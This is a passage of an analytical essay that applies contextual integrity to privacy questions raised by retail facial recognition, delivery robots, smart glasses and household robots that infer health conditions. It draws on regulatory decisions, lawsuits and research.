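Step 1 identifies at least three flows here. In the first, cameras send the retailer the face of everyone who enters, without their consent. In the second, an alert tells staff that a particular customer may be on the watchlist. The third, which is the easiest to forget, adds people to the watchlist, and it carries an accusation as well as a picture. Bunnings listed a few hundred people, using images from its own cameras and from state police, according to Pinsent Masons' *Australian tribunal decision helps shape how businesses use facial recognition technology*. The FTC alleges that Rite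 Aid collected tens of thousands of images, some of them from employees' phones and news stories.

Step 2 is more open to argument than it looks. Shopkeepers have always recognised known thieves, sometimes with the help of a photograph behind the till, and a retailer could say that the software does the same job with a better memory. This is a fair point about the alert, since its recipient and reason are much the same as before. But the software also measures the faces of customers who aren't on the list, which a guard with a photograph does not do. People entering a shop expect staff to see them, but most do not expect anyone to check who they are. Australia's Privacy Commissioner made a similar point in *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited (Privacy)* (Kind, 2025), noting that Kmart's system collected information in ways that differed from what shoppers were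 used to or might have expected. Kmart also shared its list among the participating stores, so a person suspected in one could be identified in the others.

Scanning everyone is therefore a prima facie violation, and sharing the list probably is too. Whether either is legitimate depends on the remaining steps, where the four cases differ greatly.

### Mistaken matches

The Rite Aid complaint is mainly about errors. The FTC alleges that the system produced thousands of false matches. It sometimes matched customers to people whose alleged offences had taken place thousands of miles away, and flagged one person at dozens of stores across the country. Employees who believed the alerts followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave, called the police or accused them of shoplifting in front of friends and family. False matches were more likely at stores in areas where Black or Asian residents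 were the largest group than in areas where white residents were.

Rite Aid could have avoided much of this. By the FTC's account, the company did not test the system's accuracy before using it or track false matches afterwards. In a separate summary, the FTC adds that Rite Aid broke its own policy by using blurry pictures taken in low light. To settle the charges, Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance and agreed to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. The settlement needed approval from a federal district court and the court handling the company's bankruptcy, and it meant that the allegations did not go to trial. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*, Rite Aid described the system as a pilot, run in a limited number of stores and ended more than three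 years earlier.

The New Zealand trial had much better error figures. The cameras made 225,972,004 scans, including repeat scans of the same person, which led to 1,742 alerts. Staff confirmed 1,208 of these as matches. RNZ (2025) reported that two trained employees checked each alert before anyone acted on it. Staff still approached the wrong person nine times and asked two of those people to leave, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New Zealand privacy inquiry into supermarket use of facial recognition technology*.

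There were nine wrongful approaches in 226 million scans, or about one for every 134 confirmed matches. The second figure is more useful to a guard deciding how politely to open the conversation, because the number of scans mostly reflects how many people went shopping. Staff left nearly a third of the alerts unconfirmed, so the human check probably prevented many more mistakes.

In step 3 of Nissenbaum's procedure, the wrongful approaches count as harm to the people concerned. Step 4 adds the question of who they are, since even a few errors can be unfair if they keep affecting the same group. Biometric Update's *New Zealand's privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* reported that New Zealand's Commissioner said questions remained about bias and the effects on Māori and Pacific people.

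### Necessity and proportionality

In Australia, a company generally needs consent to collect biometric information unless it reasonably believes that collecting it is necessary to take appropriate action against suspected unlawful activity. Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind decided in October 2024 that Bunnings' use of facial recognition did not qualify for this exception. She called facial recognition "the most intrusive option" in *Bunnings breached Australians' privacy with facial recognition tool*, an announcement from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner.

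On 4 February 2026, the Administrative Review Tribunal reversed her decision on this point. The regulator has since rewritten its guide for retailers, *Facial Recognition Technology* (OAIC, 2026), to reflect the ruling. The guide directs retailers to three factors that Kind had used and the Tribunal endorsed: whether the system suits the problem, whether less intrusive alternatives exist, and whether the benefits are proportionate to the loss of privacy.

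Bunnings did well on all three. Its records showed that staff in a store faced threatening or abusive behaviour at least every two to three days. The stores are very large, with several entrances, some for cars, and customers can pick up an axe or a drill from the shelves. Known offenders were a fairly small proportion of all offenders, but removing them early led to fewer violent incidents than confronting them after a theft. Employees checked the matches. If there was no match, the system deleted the customer's data in an average of 4.17 milliseconds. The Tribunal held that even this brief storage counted as collecting sensitive information, though its brevity made the intrusion easier to justify.

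Kind applied the same three factors to Kmart in August 2025 and found against the company. Kmart's system generated five or six images of each person at the entrance and again at the returns counter, and stored them so that staff could look up the arrival of a customer they doubted. Kind accepted that the system exposed some kinds of refund fraud, but found that it prevented little fraud while scanning many thousands of people who were under no suspicion. She suggested alternatives, such as moving the returns counter to the entrance, tagging goods electronically and asking for proof of purchase. She rejected Kmart's argument that an alternative should count only if it was equally effective. The Tribunal is to hear Kmart's case in early 2027, according to OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*, which treats the Bunnings matter as concluded.

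The alternatives can also harm people. Since August 2024, Kmart has required proof of purchase for change-of-mind returns. According to iTnews' *Kmart Australia's use of facial recognition breached privacy*, Kmart's owner, Wesfarmers, told reporters that refund-related threats to staff rose by 85% between then and March 2025. Wesfarmers presented the rise as a result of losing facial recognition, which is doubtful because Kmart had switched the system off in July 2022, two years before the rise. A former head of operations at Kmart linked the growing aggression to the new refund rule. The figure is better evidence that a less intrusive measure can expose the staff who enforce it to threats, and their safety is among the interests to weigh in step 3.

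| Retailer | Main target | Who checked a match | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid (US) | Shoplifting and other trouble | Employees, with little training on false matches | Five-year ban under a settlement |
| Bunnings (Australia) | Violence and theft by known offenders | A small group of staff | Scanning lawful without consent, but notice and governance inadequate |
| Kmart (Australia) | Refund fraud | Staff at the returns counter | Unlawful, now under review |
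| Foodstuffs North Island (New Zealand) | Serious retail crime | Two trained employees | Trial lawful because of its safeguards |

### Notice

The Tribunal accepted Bunnings' case on necessity but ruled against it on notice. Bunnings' early signs mentioned only video surveillance, and later ones warned that this "may include facial recognition". The Tribunal found both inadequate because neither made clear that the shop was collecting sensitive information or why. It also found that Bunnings should have carried out a documented risk assessment beforehand. Bunnings had argued that describing the system in its privacy policy would tip off offenders. The Tribunal answered that advance warning can deter them, which is reasonable because the system was meant to keep offenders away. According to the FTC, Rite Aid told customers nothing and discouraged employees from mentioning the technology.

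A clear sign at Kmart's entrance would have changed the transmission principle from "without the customer's knowledge" to "with notice". It would not have meant that customers had agreed to the scan, and the OAIC warns retailers in its guide that a sign will not generally be enough to show consent. In contextual integrity, notice can remove one objection to a flow without resolving others, such as the returns counter being in the wrong place.

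### Where the law and contextual integrity part

The FTC enforced consumer protection law, and the other bodies applied privacy statutes. None of them applied contextual integrity, but their reasoning often resembles steps 3 to 5. In *Is there a place for facial recognition in Australian society*, a blog post about the Kmart decision, Commissioner Kind came close to describing contexts. Kind asks what people expect in a particular kind of place, and whether they have to go there as part of daily life, as they do with a supermarket or pharmacy.

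The two approaches would probably agree about Rite Aid, though for partly different reasons. The complaint rests heavily on false matches and the company's failure to prevent them. If Rite Aid had secretly run a system that made no errors, much of the complaint would not have applied, but under contextual integrity the company would still have to justify checking the identity of every shopper.

Bunnings is a harder case because the Tribunal had to decide only whether the company had reasonable grounds for believing facial recognition was necessary, not whether it was. KWM points out that reasonable minds could differ on whether it was necessary. Reasonable belief is a sensible standard for deciding whether a company broke the law, but Nissenbaum's procedure is meant to establish whether a practice is justified, and a reasonable belief can be mistaken. An operator that cites the ruling as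 proof of legitimacy is therefore claiming more than the Tribunal decided.

The law also depends on categories in a way that contextual integrity does not. Australian rules are strict about biometric templates because biometric information counts as sensitive. An agent that tracked shoppers by their coats instead of their faces might escape those rules, but a woman it followed from the pregnancy tests to the till would have much the same complaint as if it had scanned her face.

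Legislation can also make a use of facial recognition lawful without showing that it is ethical. In South Australia, venues licensed for more than 30 gaming machines must use facial recognition to keep out people who are barred from gambling, so they have a lawful basis for it. But in contextual integrity, legal compulsion is only a transmission principle, and a statute can be unjust. The gambling case still looks stronger than the retail ones, because some barred gamblers asked to be excluded, and an alert about them carries out that request. Everyone else scanned at the door made no such request, and their claim against being scanned is about as strong as that of Bunnings' customers.

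### The status quo objection

Step 2 treats every new practice that departs from a norm as suspect at first, and old practices as acceptable. Critics can object that this makes the theory conservative in two ways. It hinders useful inventions just because they are new, and it protects bad customs like the village chemist's because they are old.

Nissenbaum replies that the second stage of the procedure can overturn the result of the first. Existing norms have only a presumption in their favour, which she defends because settled norms tend to reflect long experience of what works in a context. A new practice can defeat that presumption by better serving people's interests, wider values and the context's purposes. The spinach warning passes easily on all three. The chemist's custom fails because wives who know their husbands will find out may go without medicine they need.

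This answers the charge that the theory can never be used to criticise an old norm or accept a new practice. It does less about the burden of proof, which falls more heavily on new practices. Somebody has to notice that an old norm is bad before anyone assesses it, and the people it harms may have little say, whereas a new practice attracts attention as soon as it appears. An operator may reasonably resent having to defend a good new practice while the shop next door continues a worse old one.

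Another problem with the appeal to experience is that a norm such as anonymity in supermarkets may never have been anyone's considered choice. It existed because cashiers could not remember so many customers, and it did not exist in village shops, where cashiers could remember theirs. If the norm is a side effect of poor memory, it is hard to see why there should be a presumption in its favor. The best response is probably that people have come to rely on it, for example when they buy things they would rather not discuss. That is a good reason to protect the norm, but it rests on people's interests rather than the norm's age. The presumption is therefore most useful as an instruction to find out who relies on an existing arrangement before changing it.

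### What a shop is for

Step 5 assumes that people can identify a context's purposes. Health care is a fairly easy case, because most people agree that it exists to make patients better. Shops are harder, because customers might say that a shop exists to supply them with goods, its owners that it exists to make money, and its staff that it should provide a living without getting them hurt. If the purpose is profit, a camera that works out which customers will pay more serves the context well.

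Nissenbaum addresses part of this in her 2015 paper by rejecting the idea that a context is just a company's business model. If it were, each company would set the standard others use to judge it. Shopping as a social practice has purposes that no single retailer sets. But her argument doesn't establish what those purposes are, or how to rank them when they conflict.

The Australian decisions show how much this can matter. Kmart said that the system gave staff the confidence to refuse doubtful refunds, and made customers less likely to turn aggressive because the evidence was at hand. Kind treated these as conveniences and benefits, separate from the action against fraud for which the scanning had to be necessary. In the Bunnings case, the Tribunal counted the staff's feeling of greater safety in the system's favour. Bunnings had a much worse problem with violence, so the two results may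 well be consistent. Still, anyone who thinks of a shop primarily as a workplace will give the staff's feelings more weight than someone who thinks of it as a place to buy things.

An operator can sometimes avoid the dispute over purpose by checking whether the verdict is the same under each proposed purpose. Rite Aid's system fails under any of them, because false accusations drive away customers and put employees into needless confrontations. The robot that tells a stranger about the pregnancy tests also fails under any of them. Bunnings' system passes easily if safety at work comes first, but looks more doubtful if the main purpose is to let people buy things without identifying themselves. In cases like this, the honest course is for the operator to state which purpose it relied on, so that customers and staff can challenge the decision.

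### Context gaming

Both questions about a flow are harder to answer if the operator has been influencing the answers. Noah Apthorpe uses the term "context gaming" for companies shaping what people expect, or exploiting cues in the setting, until a questionable flow looks normal. His talk at the 2026 symposium, as summarised by Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, mentions dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make.

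A shop could do this gradually. In an invented example, a supermarket first offers a discount to customers who pay by face. A year later, a screen at the entrance greets those customers by name. By the third year, the cameras scan everyone, and a survey finds that most shoppers expect it and don't much mind. An auditor who compared the scanning with current expectations would then find no departure from them. Kind remarked that Kmart's technology was not what shoppers were used to when Kmart introduced it, and that remark would no longer apply here either.

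Privacy advocates have the same worry about the Bunnings ruling, on a larger scale. They fear it will normalise mass collection, Pinsent Masons reports. So far, Australians don't seem to have got used to the technology. The share who consider facial recognition one of their biggest privacy risks rose from 27% in 2023 to 45% in 2026, according to the survey that OAIC cites. But Bunnings and Kmart received heavy publicity during that period, and a quieter introduction might have produced a different trend.

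Apthorpe's remedy is to pair contextual integrity with the EU principle of data minimisation. He argues that the two tests have largely independent weaknesses. Making customers more relaxed does not change what a function technically requires, nor does redefining a company's purpose change what people find appropriate. He uses Discord's methods for checking users' ages and Meta's use of AI to personalise advertising to show how the tests can give different results.

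Data minimisation can reveal a problem with the supermarket that greets people by name. To take a payment by face, the shop needs templates of the customers who signed up, which it can ask for at the till. It does not need to scan the other customers at the entrance. This conclusion would be the same in the first year and the third, whatever the survey found.

Contextual integrity can rule out a flow that data minimisation alone would allow. Suppose a warehouse wants to stop its employees drinking during shifts, and a supermarket's agent agrees to help. When an employee buys alcohol during working hours, the agent sends the warehouse the person's name and the time, then deletes its own copy. It would be hard to serve this purpose with less data, so the flow satisfies data minimisation, though other parts of EU law might well forbid it. The flow still violates contextual integrity, because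 shops do not report their customers' purchases to employers.

An operator can still try to game both tests by choosing how to word its purpose. Kmart described its intended action partly as consulting its face database. Kind rejected this as circular, since the only practical way to consult a face database is to collect faces. A milder version of the problem arose with Bunnings. Kind wanted to measure the system against all crime in the stores, including first offences that it could not have prevented. The Tribunal accepted a narrower target, repeat offending by known people, and noted that no other security measure could do what facial recognition did for that target.

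Bunnings may have chosen such a narrow purpose in good faith, since its staff faced real violence and repeat offenders were a large part of the problem. But a purpose that narrow largely determines what counts as necessary. An auditor should therefore ask what the operator was trying to achieve before it chose the technology, and look for documents from that time. Kmart's own standards required it to compare the system with the alternatives, and Kind found no evidence that it had done so before the cameras went live.

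## Recording: when sensing becomes a flow of information

A delivery robot has to detect pedestrians to avoid hitting them, but it doesn't have to keep data about them afterwards. People use "recording" for both, and for several practices in between, so they can argue about whether a robot may record the pavement without noticing that they mean different things.

### Five stages

Sensed information can pass through five stages. In the invented example below, a delivery robot passes a man who is leaving a clinic.

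| Stage | What the robot does | Who can learn about the man |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary reading | Measures his distance and speed, steers round him and overwrites the data | Nobody |
| Buffer | Holds the last 30 seconds of video and overwrites it unless there is a collision | Nobody, unless something saves the clip |
| Stored record | Saves the video of its whole trip | Anyone with access to the operator's storage |
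| Linked record | Matches the video to his customer account | The same people, who now also know who he is |
| Reuse | Passes the video to a developer for training other models | The developer and its contractors |

Information can skip stages. A video of a customer opening the robot's lid is linked to an account from the start, because the robot has a record of whose lunch it is carrying. A live stream can reach someone without being stored.

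### When information reaches a recipient

A flow of information needs a recipient. If the robot itself counts as the recipient, a flow begins with its first sensor reading. EU law applies almost as early. According to the *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, glasses that merely capture information about an identifiable person are already processing personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) then applies, with some exceptions. This rule is sensible for assigning legal duties because it leaves companies few ways to avoid them, but it is less convincing as an account of who has learned something. Few people mind, for example, that an automatic door senses everyone who approaches it.

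A flow can begin before a person looks at the data. A landlord with a month of unwatched video from a tenant's bedroom has already wronged the tenant, and can watch it whenever he likes.

It seems best to count information as having reached a recipient once somebody can learn it from the agent. By this test, a stored record has a recipient even if nobody opens it, but a momentary reading has none unless somebody can tap into it. Whether a buffer has a recipient depends on what can trigger a save. If only a collision can, nobody is able to learn about the man at the clinic. If a technician can save the clip at any time, the operator has a recording, even though the operator deletes it every 30 seconds.

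Data can matter even when it is kept very briefly. Bunnings' system held most faces for only a few milliseconds, but that was long enough to alert staff to any match.

Linking and reuse change a flow that already exists. Linking changes the information type, from "a man left a clinic" to "this customer left a clinic". Reuse changes the recipient and usually the transmission principle, so an operator that had good reasons for storing the video must still justify the reuse separately.

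### A robot that keeps nothing

Suppose a care robot helps an elderly woman in her bathroom. It uses a camera, processes everything on board and wipes its memory when it leaves. Nobody can learn anything from the robot, so no information has flowed. Contextual integrity therefore gives no grounds for objecting to the robot, though many people would still not want it there.

They are reluctant partly because they reasonably doubt the word "nothing". In *Position*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that designers of embodied AI should build privacy into every stage of its operation. They describe a robot that anonymises faces but logs its own movements. If the log shows it often making the precise movements needed to fetch anti-tremor medication, someone could work out that the resident has Parkinson's disease. Maps and error reports can retain information in similar ways. The operator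 could also use an overnight software update to change what the robot keeps, and the woman would have no way of noticing.

Even if she were certain of all this, she might still feel uneasy. The EDPB warns that people who think somebody may be recording them can change their behaviour and become less spontaneous. That is a loss even if no information flows, and Gavison's account of privacy as limited access describes it better than contextual integrity does. An operator therefore shouldn't treat the absence of a flow as permission to put a camera in a bathroom.

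### A robot with someone watching

Suppose the robot gets stuck between the bath and the door, and an employee in another city looks through its camera to steer it out. The robot still stores nothing, but a stranger has seen the woman in her bath. The promise "we never store video" would be true but leave out the flow she cares about most.

In Chicago, remote staff monitor the delivery robots and can step in when complications arise, according to the GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. People can also view footage much later, when it is reused. Doczi, writing for Electronic Frontiers Australia, describes reports that a subcontractor in Kenya reviewed footage from smart glasses to help train AI. Whistleblowers said the footage showed people undressing, having sex and using the bathroom.

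A remote employee watching through a pavement robot is not obviously worse than a courier, who also sees everyone on the route, but passers-by can see the courier looking and don't know that the employee is. In the bathroom, the flow might be acceptable if the employee could connect only when the robot was stuck, saw only a rough outline of the room, and could not save it. The woman should also hear a warning first and be able to refuse. Looser conditions would do on the pavement, where people expect strangers to see them briefly. In either place, the company running the robot should list the remote employee separately as a recipient, because "the company" suggests that only a computer receives the images.

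### The argument from navigation

Operators commonly defend their robots' cameras by pointing out that the robots need to see where they are going. As an argument for recording, this goes:

1. A robot that moves among people must detect them, or it will hit them.
2. It needs cameras to do so.
3. People in public places are visible to anyone who passes.
4. So the operator may record people in public places.

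The first premise is true, and the second is true of many robots, although they may not need very sharp pictures. Together they justify a momentary reading but not storage, because a pedestrian's position stops mattering to the robot once the robot has gone past. The third premise doesn't justify storage either, because being visible to passers-by is different from being recorded, as Nissenbaum argued about shopping baskets. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, makes the same point about smart glasses, saying that being seen in public "shouldn't mean it's suddenly okay to catalog and identify everyone".

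An operator that wants to keep video needs further arguments. One is that video can show who was at fault in a collision, which may help an injured pedestrian as much as the company. This justifies a buffer that the robot saves when it hits something.

The operator can also argue that navigation depends on stored video. A robot may avoid a child on a scooter because its developers trained it on video of other children on scooters. If so, a company that kept no video might run a more dangerous robot. This is a good reason to keep some video of unusual situations for as long as the developers need it, with faces masked if the model can learn without them. It only weakly supports keeping video of every trip indefinitely, and it doesn't support licensing the video to other companies whose models will never steer a robot.

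### The lawsuits against Coco and Serve

Two lawsuits in Illinois involve nearly all of these stages. Coco Robotics and Serve Robotics run all of the roughly 100 delivery robots in Chicago. On 9 October 2026, a customer of each company filed a proposed class action against it in Cook County under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act. This 2008 law requires companies to give written notice and get written consent before they collect scans of a person's face or hand geometry. Oberoi reported both sides' positions in the Chicago Sun-Times article *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies*.

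Mitchell Breidinger received a DoorDash order from a Coco robot in September 2025, and Barry Schain received three Uber Eats orders from Serve robots. Both say nobody told them the robots were collecting biometric data. Their complaints allege that cameras and lidar take three-dimensional measurements of customers' faces and hands as they unlock the compartment, and that the robots also scan people they meet on the pavement. One complaint alleges that Coco shares data with OpenAI for AI training, and the other that Serve licenses video and lidar data to other companies to train their models.

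Both companies deny the claims. Carl Hansen, Coco's head of government relations, said Coco has not collected biometric data in Chicago and has therefore never shared any. Serve said that its robots use cameras and sensors to navigate safely, that it does not use the data to identify individuals, and that it did not design its systems to create biometric profiles. The plaintiffs want $1,000 for each negligent violation, $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, and orders requiring the companies to comply with the law. No ruling has been reported on the facts or on whether the two men may represent other customers.

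Serve's denial is mostly about linked records. It would be consistent with storing video of pedestrians and letting other companies train on it. Coco's denial is broader, but it is also limited to biometric data, and a company could truthfully make it while keeping ordinary video. This isn't evidence of evasion, since the lawsuits are about biometric data, but readers can't learn from either statement what happens to the video.

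The law may apply very early in the sequence. It forbids companies to "collect, capture, purchase, receive through trade, or otherwise obtain" biometric information without taking the required steps (quoted in Gordon, 2018). "Capture" might cover a measurement that the robot discards at once. It may be harder to decide whether a lidar measurement of someone reaching for a sandwich counts as a scan of their hand geometry.

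An analysis based on contextual integrity could be stricter or more lenient than the law. Someone who orders lunch probably doesn't expect video of the handover to train another company's models. If the allegation about training is true, the flow is a prima facie violation whether or not anybody measured a face, and the companies could win in court and still owe their customers a justification. But a robot might measure a customer's hand only to avoid shutting the lid on it, then discard the measurement. Contextual integrity would give little reason to object to that, even if the law required written consent.

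The allegation about pedestrians could be the most awkward for the companies, because someone walking to the bus stop can't give written consent in an app before the robot arrives, as a customer can. If the robots do scan passers-by under the law, notifying customers won't fix the problem, and the companies would have to stop taking the measurements. The city's delivery robot programme ends after May 2027 unless the City Council renews it, so the council could make limits on retention and reuse a condition of renewal, however the lawsuits turn out.

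### Smart glasses and the people in view

Delivery robots are easy to spot, but smart glasses look much like ordinary glasses, even though they contain cameras, microphones and often an AI assistant. In *Tech Companies Are Trying to Shift the Entire Concept of Privacy (Again)*, an article for the EFF, Klosowski (2026) argues that companies used to present privacy as a personal choice but now sell products that make it depend even more on the choices of others. The examples include Meta's and Google's glasses, an Apple Watch feature that records or summarises the wearer's day, and Amazon's Bee devices, which can transcribe everything said nearby. Klosowski accepts that privacy was never purely individual, but says one person's choices now reach further into the physical world, where they involve strangers and colleagues as well as family and friends.

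Janusz Swierczynski, a researcher quoted by the University of Oxford (2026), also objects to defining privacy as control, because other people's devices increasingly hold data about bystanders, who cannot control it. A wearer who accepts the terms of service consents only for information about the wearer, and the bystander has not consented.

Bystanders may not know they are being recorded. Meta's glasses blink a small white light when they take a photo or video. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) cites a study by the German organisation HateAid in which 61% of adults did not recognise the light as a recording signal and 65% could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones. HateAid is campaigning for a sales ban, so figures from a less invested source would be useful, but the light would be a poor warning even if the true figure were half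 as high. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, told Soares that people who do notice must then walk up to the wearer and ask for the footage to be deleted, but few people will ask that of a stranger.

Defenders of smart glasses often reply that phones can film people too. The EFF answers that the glasses are designed to look like ordinary eyewear, and that reviewers' friends often didn't notice the cameras. People usually have to hold up a phone to film, which gives those nearby a chance to turn away. Klosowski also told Gizmodo that glasses are made to be worn all day, which even a chest-mounted camera is not. The comparison with phones is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks strangers should never film one another, but it is a weaker defence of cameras that people often don't notice.

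Meta also announced in July that its glasses will stop recording if they detect that something is covering the light, according to the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), in *歐盟發布智慧眼鏡隱私指引 防堵錄影功能侵害民眾權益*. In October, Amazon's Indian site was still selling stickers to block the light, and one advertisement suggested using them to film business meetings secretly. Even a tamper-proof light would not help the 61%.

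Other makers have planned limits on what their glasses can do. Gizmodo reported that Brilliant Labs planned for its Halo glasses to sense their surroundings for an AI assistant without taking photos or videos. The design firm ZURB says Apple's planned glasses will reportedly process data on the device, without facial recognition or constant recording. These are only reported plans, but they are more promising than a better indicator light because they would remove some information flows instead of signaling them.

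Someone who takes a photo with a wearable camera and shows it only to a friend is usually exempt from the GDPR, because the law does not cover purely personal activities. The device's maker and the AI provider are not exempt for their own processing, and the European Data Protection Board says they cannot pass their duties on to wearers. It suggests bright lights, sounds and smartphone notifications, and wants bystanders to understand when someone is filming them, even in public.

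A bystander can't learn from any of these signals what will happen to the footage later. Under the GDPR, a company can sometimes use personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the person's interests. The EDPB thinks this would be very hard to show for training AI on images of bystanders, according to *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers* (Rijo, 2026). But EU governments are backing a change that would explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a basis for AI training. Their version also drops an unconditional right to object that the European Commission had proposed. In the Netherlands, campaigners and a consumer organisation have asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's glasses and to stop the company training AI on recordings of people there. They expect a ruling by 24 December.

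The right to object is less useful to bystanders than to users, because people who don't know they were filmed have no reason to object. A rule that keeps bystanders' images out of training by default would protect them better than any complaints procedure.

### Limits built into the agent

Designers can also prevent a flow by limiting what an agent captures or keeps. Processing on the device keeps information from the operator and its cloud provider, but not from the device's owner. A dinner guest may care much more about what the host can see than about what reaches a data centre. The Atlantic Council's *Smart glasses are the blind spot in US privacy law* asks whether biometric privacy laws apply at all if faceprints never leave a device. The answer is clearer under contextual integrity, because if the glasses can tell the wearer a stranger's name, information about the stranger has reached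 a recipient, wherever the software ran.

Fan and colleagues propose combining several limits in a framework called SPINE, which sorts situations into four levels of privacy.

| Level | Example | What the robot senses | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | A park | Full colour and depth video, with cloud processing | Logs, including sensor data |
| Internal | An office corridor | Video with faces and number plates masked | Logs without identifying features |
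| Confidential | A private office | A restricted view, with irrelevant details masked | Encrypted logs, for the session only |
| Restricted | A bathroom | Lidar or sparse depth data, with the camera off | Nothing after the task |

If any part of a task triggers a higher level, the robot moves to that level and stays there until the trigger clears or an audit resolves it. This is better than masking the pictures and forgetting about the logs. The scheme's weak point is how it handles parks. Fan and colleagues treat the public level as outside the GDPR and let the robot keep its sensor data for debugging, but parks have people in them, and the EDPB insists that people keep their data protection rights in public. They also suggest elsewhere in the paper that bystanders should raise the level. Under that rule, a robot in a busy park would have to mask faces, which seems right.

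The framework also assumes that nobody can reconstruct a picture from lidar data, whereas the Chicago complaints allege that lidar measures faces and hands. Either could be correct for a particular device, depending on its resolution and how close people come to it, so an operator should test its own sensor before calling it anonymous.

### What masking costs

To measure how much masking impairs navigation, Fan and colleagues ran a navigation program through simulated buildings and pixelated its camera images. In buildings used for training, the program reached its destination 66% of the time with clear images, 63% with light pixelation, 46% at the next setting and 39% at the strongest. In unfamiliar buildings, the corresponding rates were 51%, 59%, 36% and 34%. The rise from 51% to 59% is probably due to chance, which suggests that small differences in these results mean little.

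A second measure, which also penalises detours, dropped by 43% at the setting where success in familiar buildings dropped by 30%. The robot still arrived fairly often but took less direct routes. In a real home, that could cancel some of the benefit, since a lost robot spends longer in other people's rooms.

These results make the second premise of the argument from navigation look less absolute. A robot may need a camera but still manage with slightly blurred images. However, the program followed directions through buildings and didn't have to avoid pedestrians. A failure rate that is tolerable indoors could be dangerous beside a road. The experiment also measured only how much masking worsened navigation. Fan and colleagues say that pixelation strength doesn't fully measure privacy protection, so we can't tell from these results whether the light setting would hide anyone's identity.

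They also tested no-record zones, using a small wheeled vehicle in an area four metres square that stood in for a home. The vehicle drove freely from the living room to the kitchen. Its rules required it to pixelate its images or lower its camera before entering the study, and barred it from the bedroom. One task Fan and colleagues had in mind was checking rooms for elderly people who have fallen, and a robot barred from the bedroom will miss anyone who falls there. The framework's restricted mode, which would let the robot enter with its camera off, suits that task better than a ban.

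Deletion periods, by contrast, don't affect the robot's performance at the time. They cause problems later, when a developer cannot find out why a robot stopped in the middle of a crossing, or when a pedestrian says that it ran over her foot and there is no video to prove it. An operator could meet most of these needs by keeping a log of positions and commands without pictures and saving the buffer after a collision or an emergency stop, and could delete everything else within hours. The police can also request anything it keeps for longer.

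## Inference: when an agent concludes what nobody told it

An inference is information about a person that an agent derives from what it has sensed or stored. Recording preserves what the sensors picked up, and disclosure passes information to someone else. Inference adds information that no sensor captured and nobody supplied, and it may be wrong. An operator can delete a video within hours and still keep what its agent concluded from it.

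An agent can infer something without disclosing it. In *SkillPrivus*, Fernandez-Espinosa, Ngong and colleagues (2026) audited add-ons for AI assistants by reading their code and instructions, and treated inferring as a separate operation from reading, saving, sending and deleting. One add-on for searching browsing history also inferred what type of device the user had. It sent no data, but the audit flagged the inference because the task didn't require it. Across 563 add-ons that handle personal data, unwarranted inference accounted for only 3.2% of the flagged operations. The share could be quite different for robots, since a vision model can draw conclusions it wasn't explicitly programmed to draw.

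### Three clues to diabetes

Suppose a household robot notices that a resident follows a special diet and owns a glucose monitor and an insulin pen. It concludes that she has diabetes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Human-Robot Interaction in Embodied Intelligence Demands a Shift From Static Privacy Controls*. They describe the three observations as non-sensitive and the conclusion as highly sensitive.

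This is hard to accept for the insulin pen, because hardly anyone without diabetes needs insulin, so whoever recognises the pen has practically learned the diagnosis. The glucose monitor is weaker evidence, because some people without diabetes wear one to see how food affects them, and the diet alone could have many explanations. The resident may well put the pen away before guests arrive, which would suggest that she already considered it sensitive.

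How much a clue reveals also depends on who sees it. A plumber might mistake the pen for a marker, while a vision model trained on millions of product photos probably won't. Contextual integrity handles this better than a list of sensitive objects does, because applying it means considering what a particular recipient learns.

A list of sensitive objects doesn't help in a home where none are on view. The robot might never see the pen or the monitor, and notice only that the resident drinks a lot of water, gets up several times a night, buys sugar-free drinks, eats at fixed hours and keeps glucose tablets by the bed. Few people would think to hide any of these.

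### How weak clues add up

Made-up numbers can illustrate how much the robot could infer from such habits. Suppose 10% of people like the resident have diabetes, and each of the five habits is three times as likely in someone who has it as in someone who doesn't.

The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Each observation multiplies the odds by 3, so five independent observations multiply them by 3⁵, or 243. The odds become 243 to 9, or 27 to 1, which is a probability of 27/28 (about 96%).

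| Habits observed | Odds of diabetes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Two | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| Three | 27 to 9 | 75% |
| Four | 81 to 9 | 90% |
| Five | 243 to 9 | 96% |

No single habit would make the robot more than 25% confident of a diagnosis. A designer who checked the five habits separately could therefore approve them all and still end up with a robot that is nearly certain of one.

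The calculation assumes that having one habit does not make another more likely, either among people with diabetes or among people without it. That is clearly false here, since people who drink a lot of water are more likely to get up at night. If getting up adds no information once the robot knows about the water, only four observations count and the probability of diabetes is 90%. If all five habits always occurred together, they would count as one observation and the probability would be 25%. A robot that treated all five as independent would be far too confident.

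Dependence can also make the evidence stronger. People who avoid sugar rarely keep glucose tablets by the bed unless they need to treat low blood sugar. The two habits seldom occur together in people without diabetes, so the pair may be stronger evidence of diabetes than the product 3 × 3.

The result also depends on how common the condition is. If only 1% of people like her had it, the same five independent observations would give a probability of 71%, and the robot would be wrong about more than a quarter of the people it flagged. In a shared home, the robot may also be combining several people's habits, such as a mother's water and her son's sugar-free cola.

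Research on images suggests that much of the problem comes from combining clues. *MultiPriv* (2025) tested more than 50 vision-language models, which take both images and text, and concluded that privacy risk comes mainly from reasoning rather than from perception alone. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) points to studies in which signals from several images produced increasingly detailed profiles. A household robot sees the same few people every day, so it will have many observations to combine.

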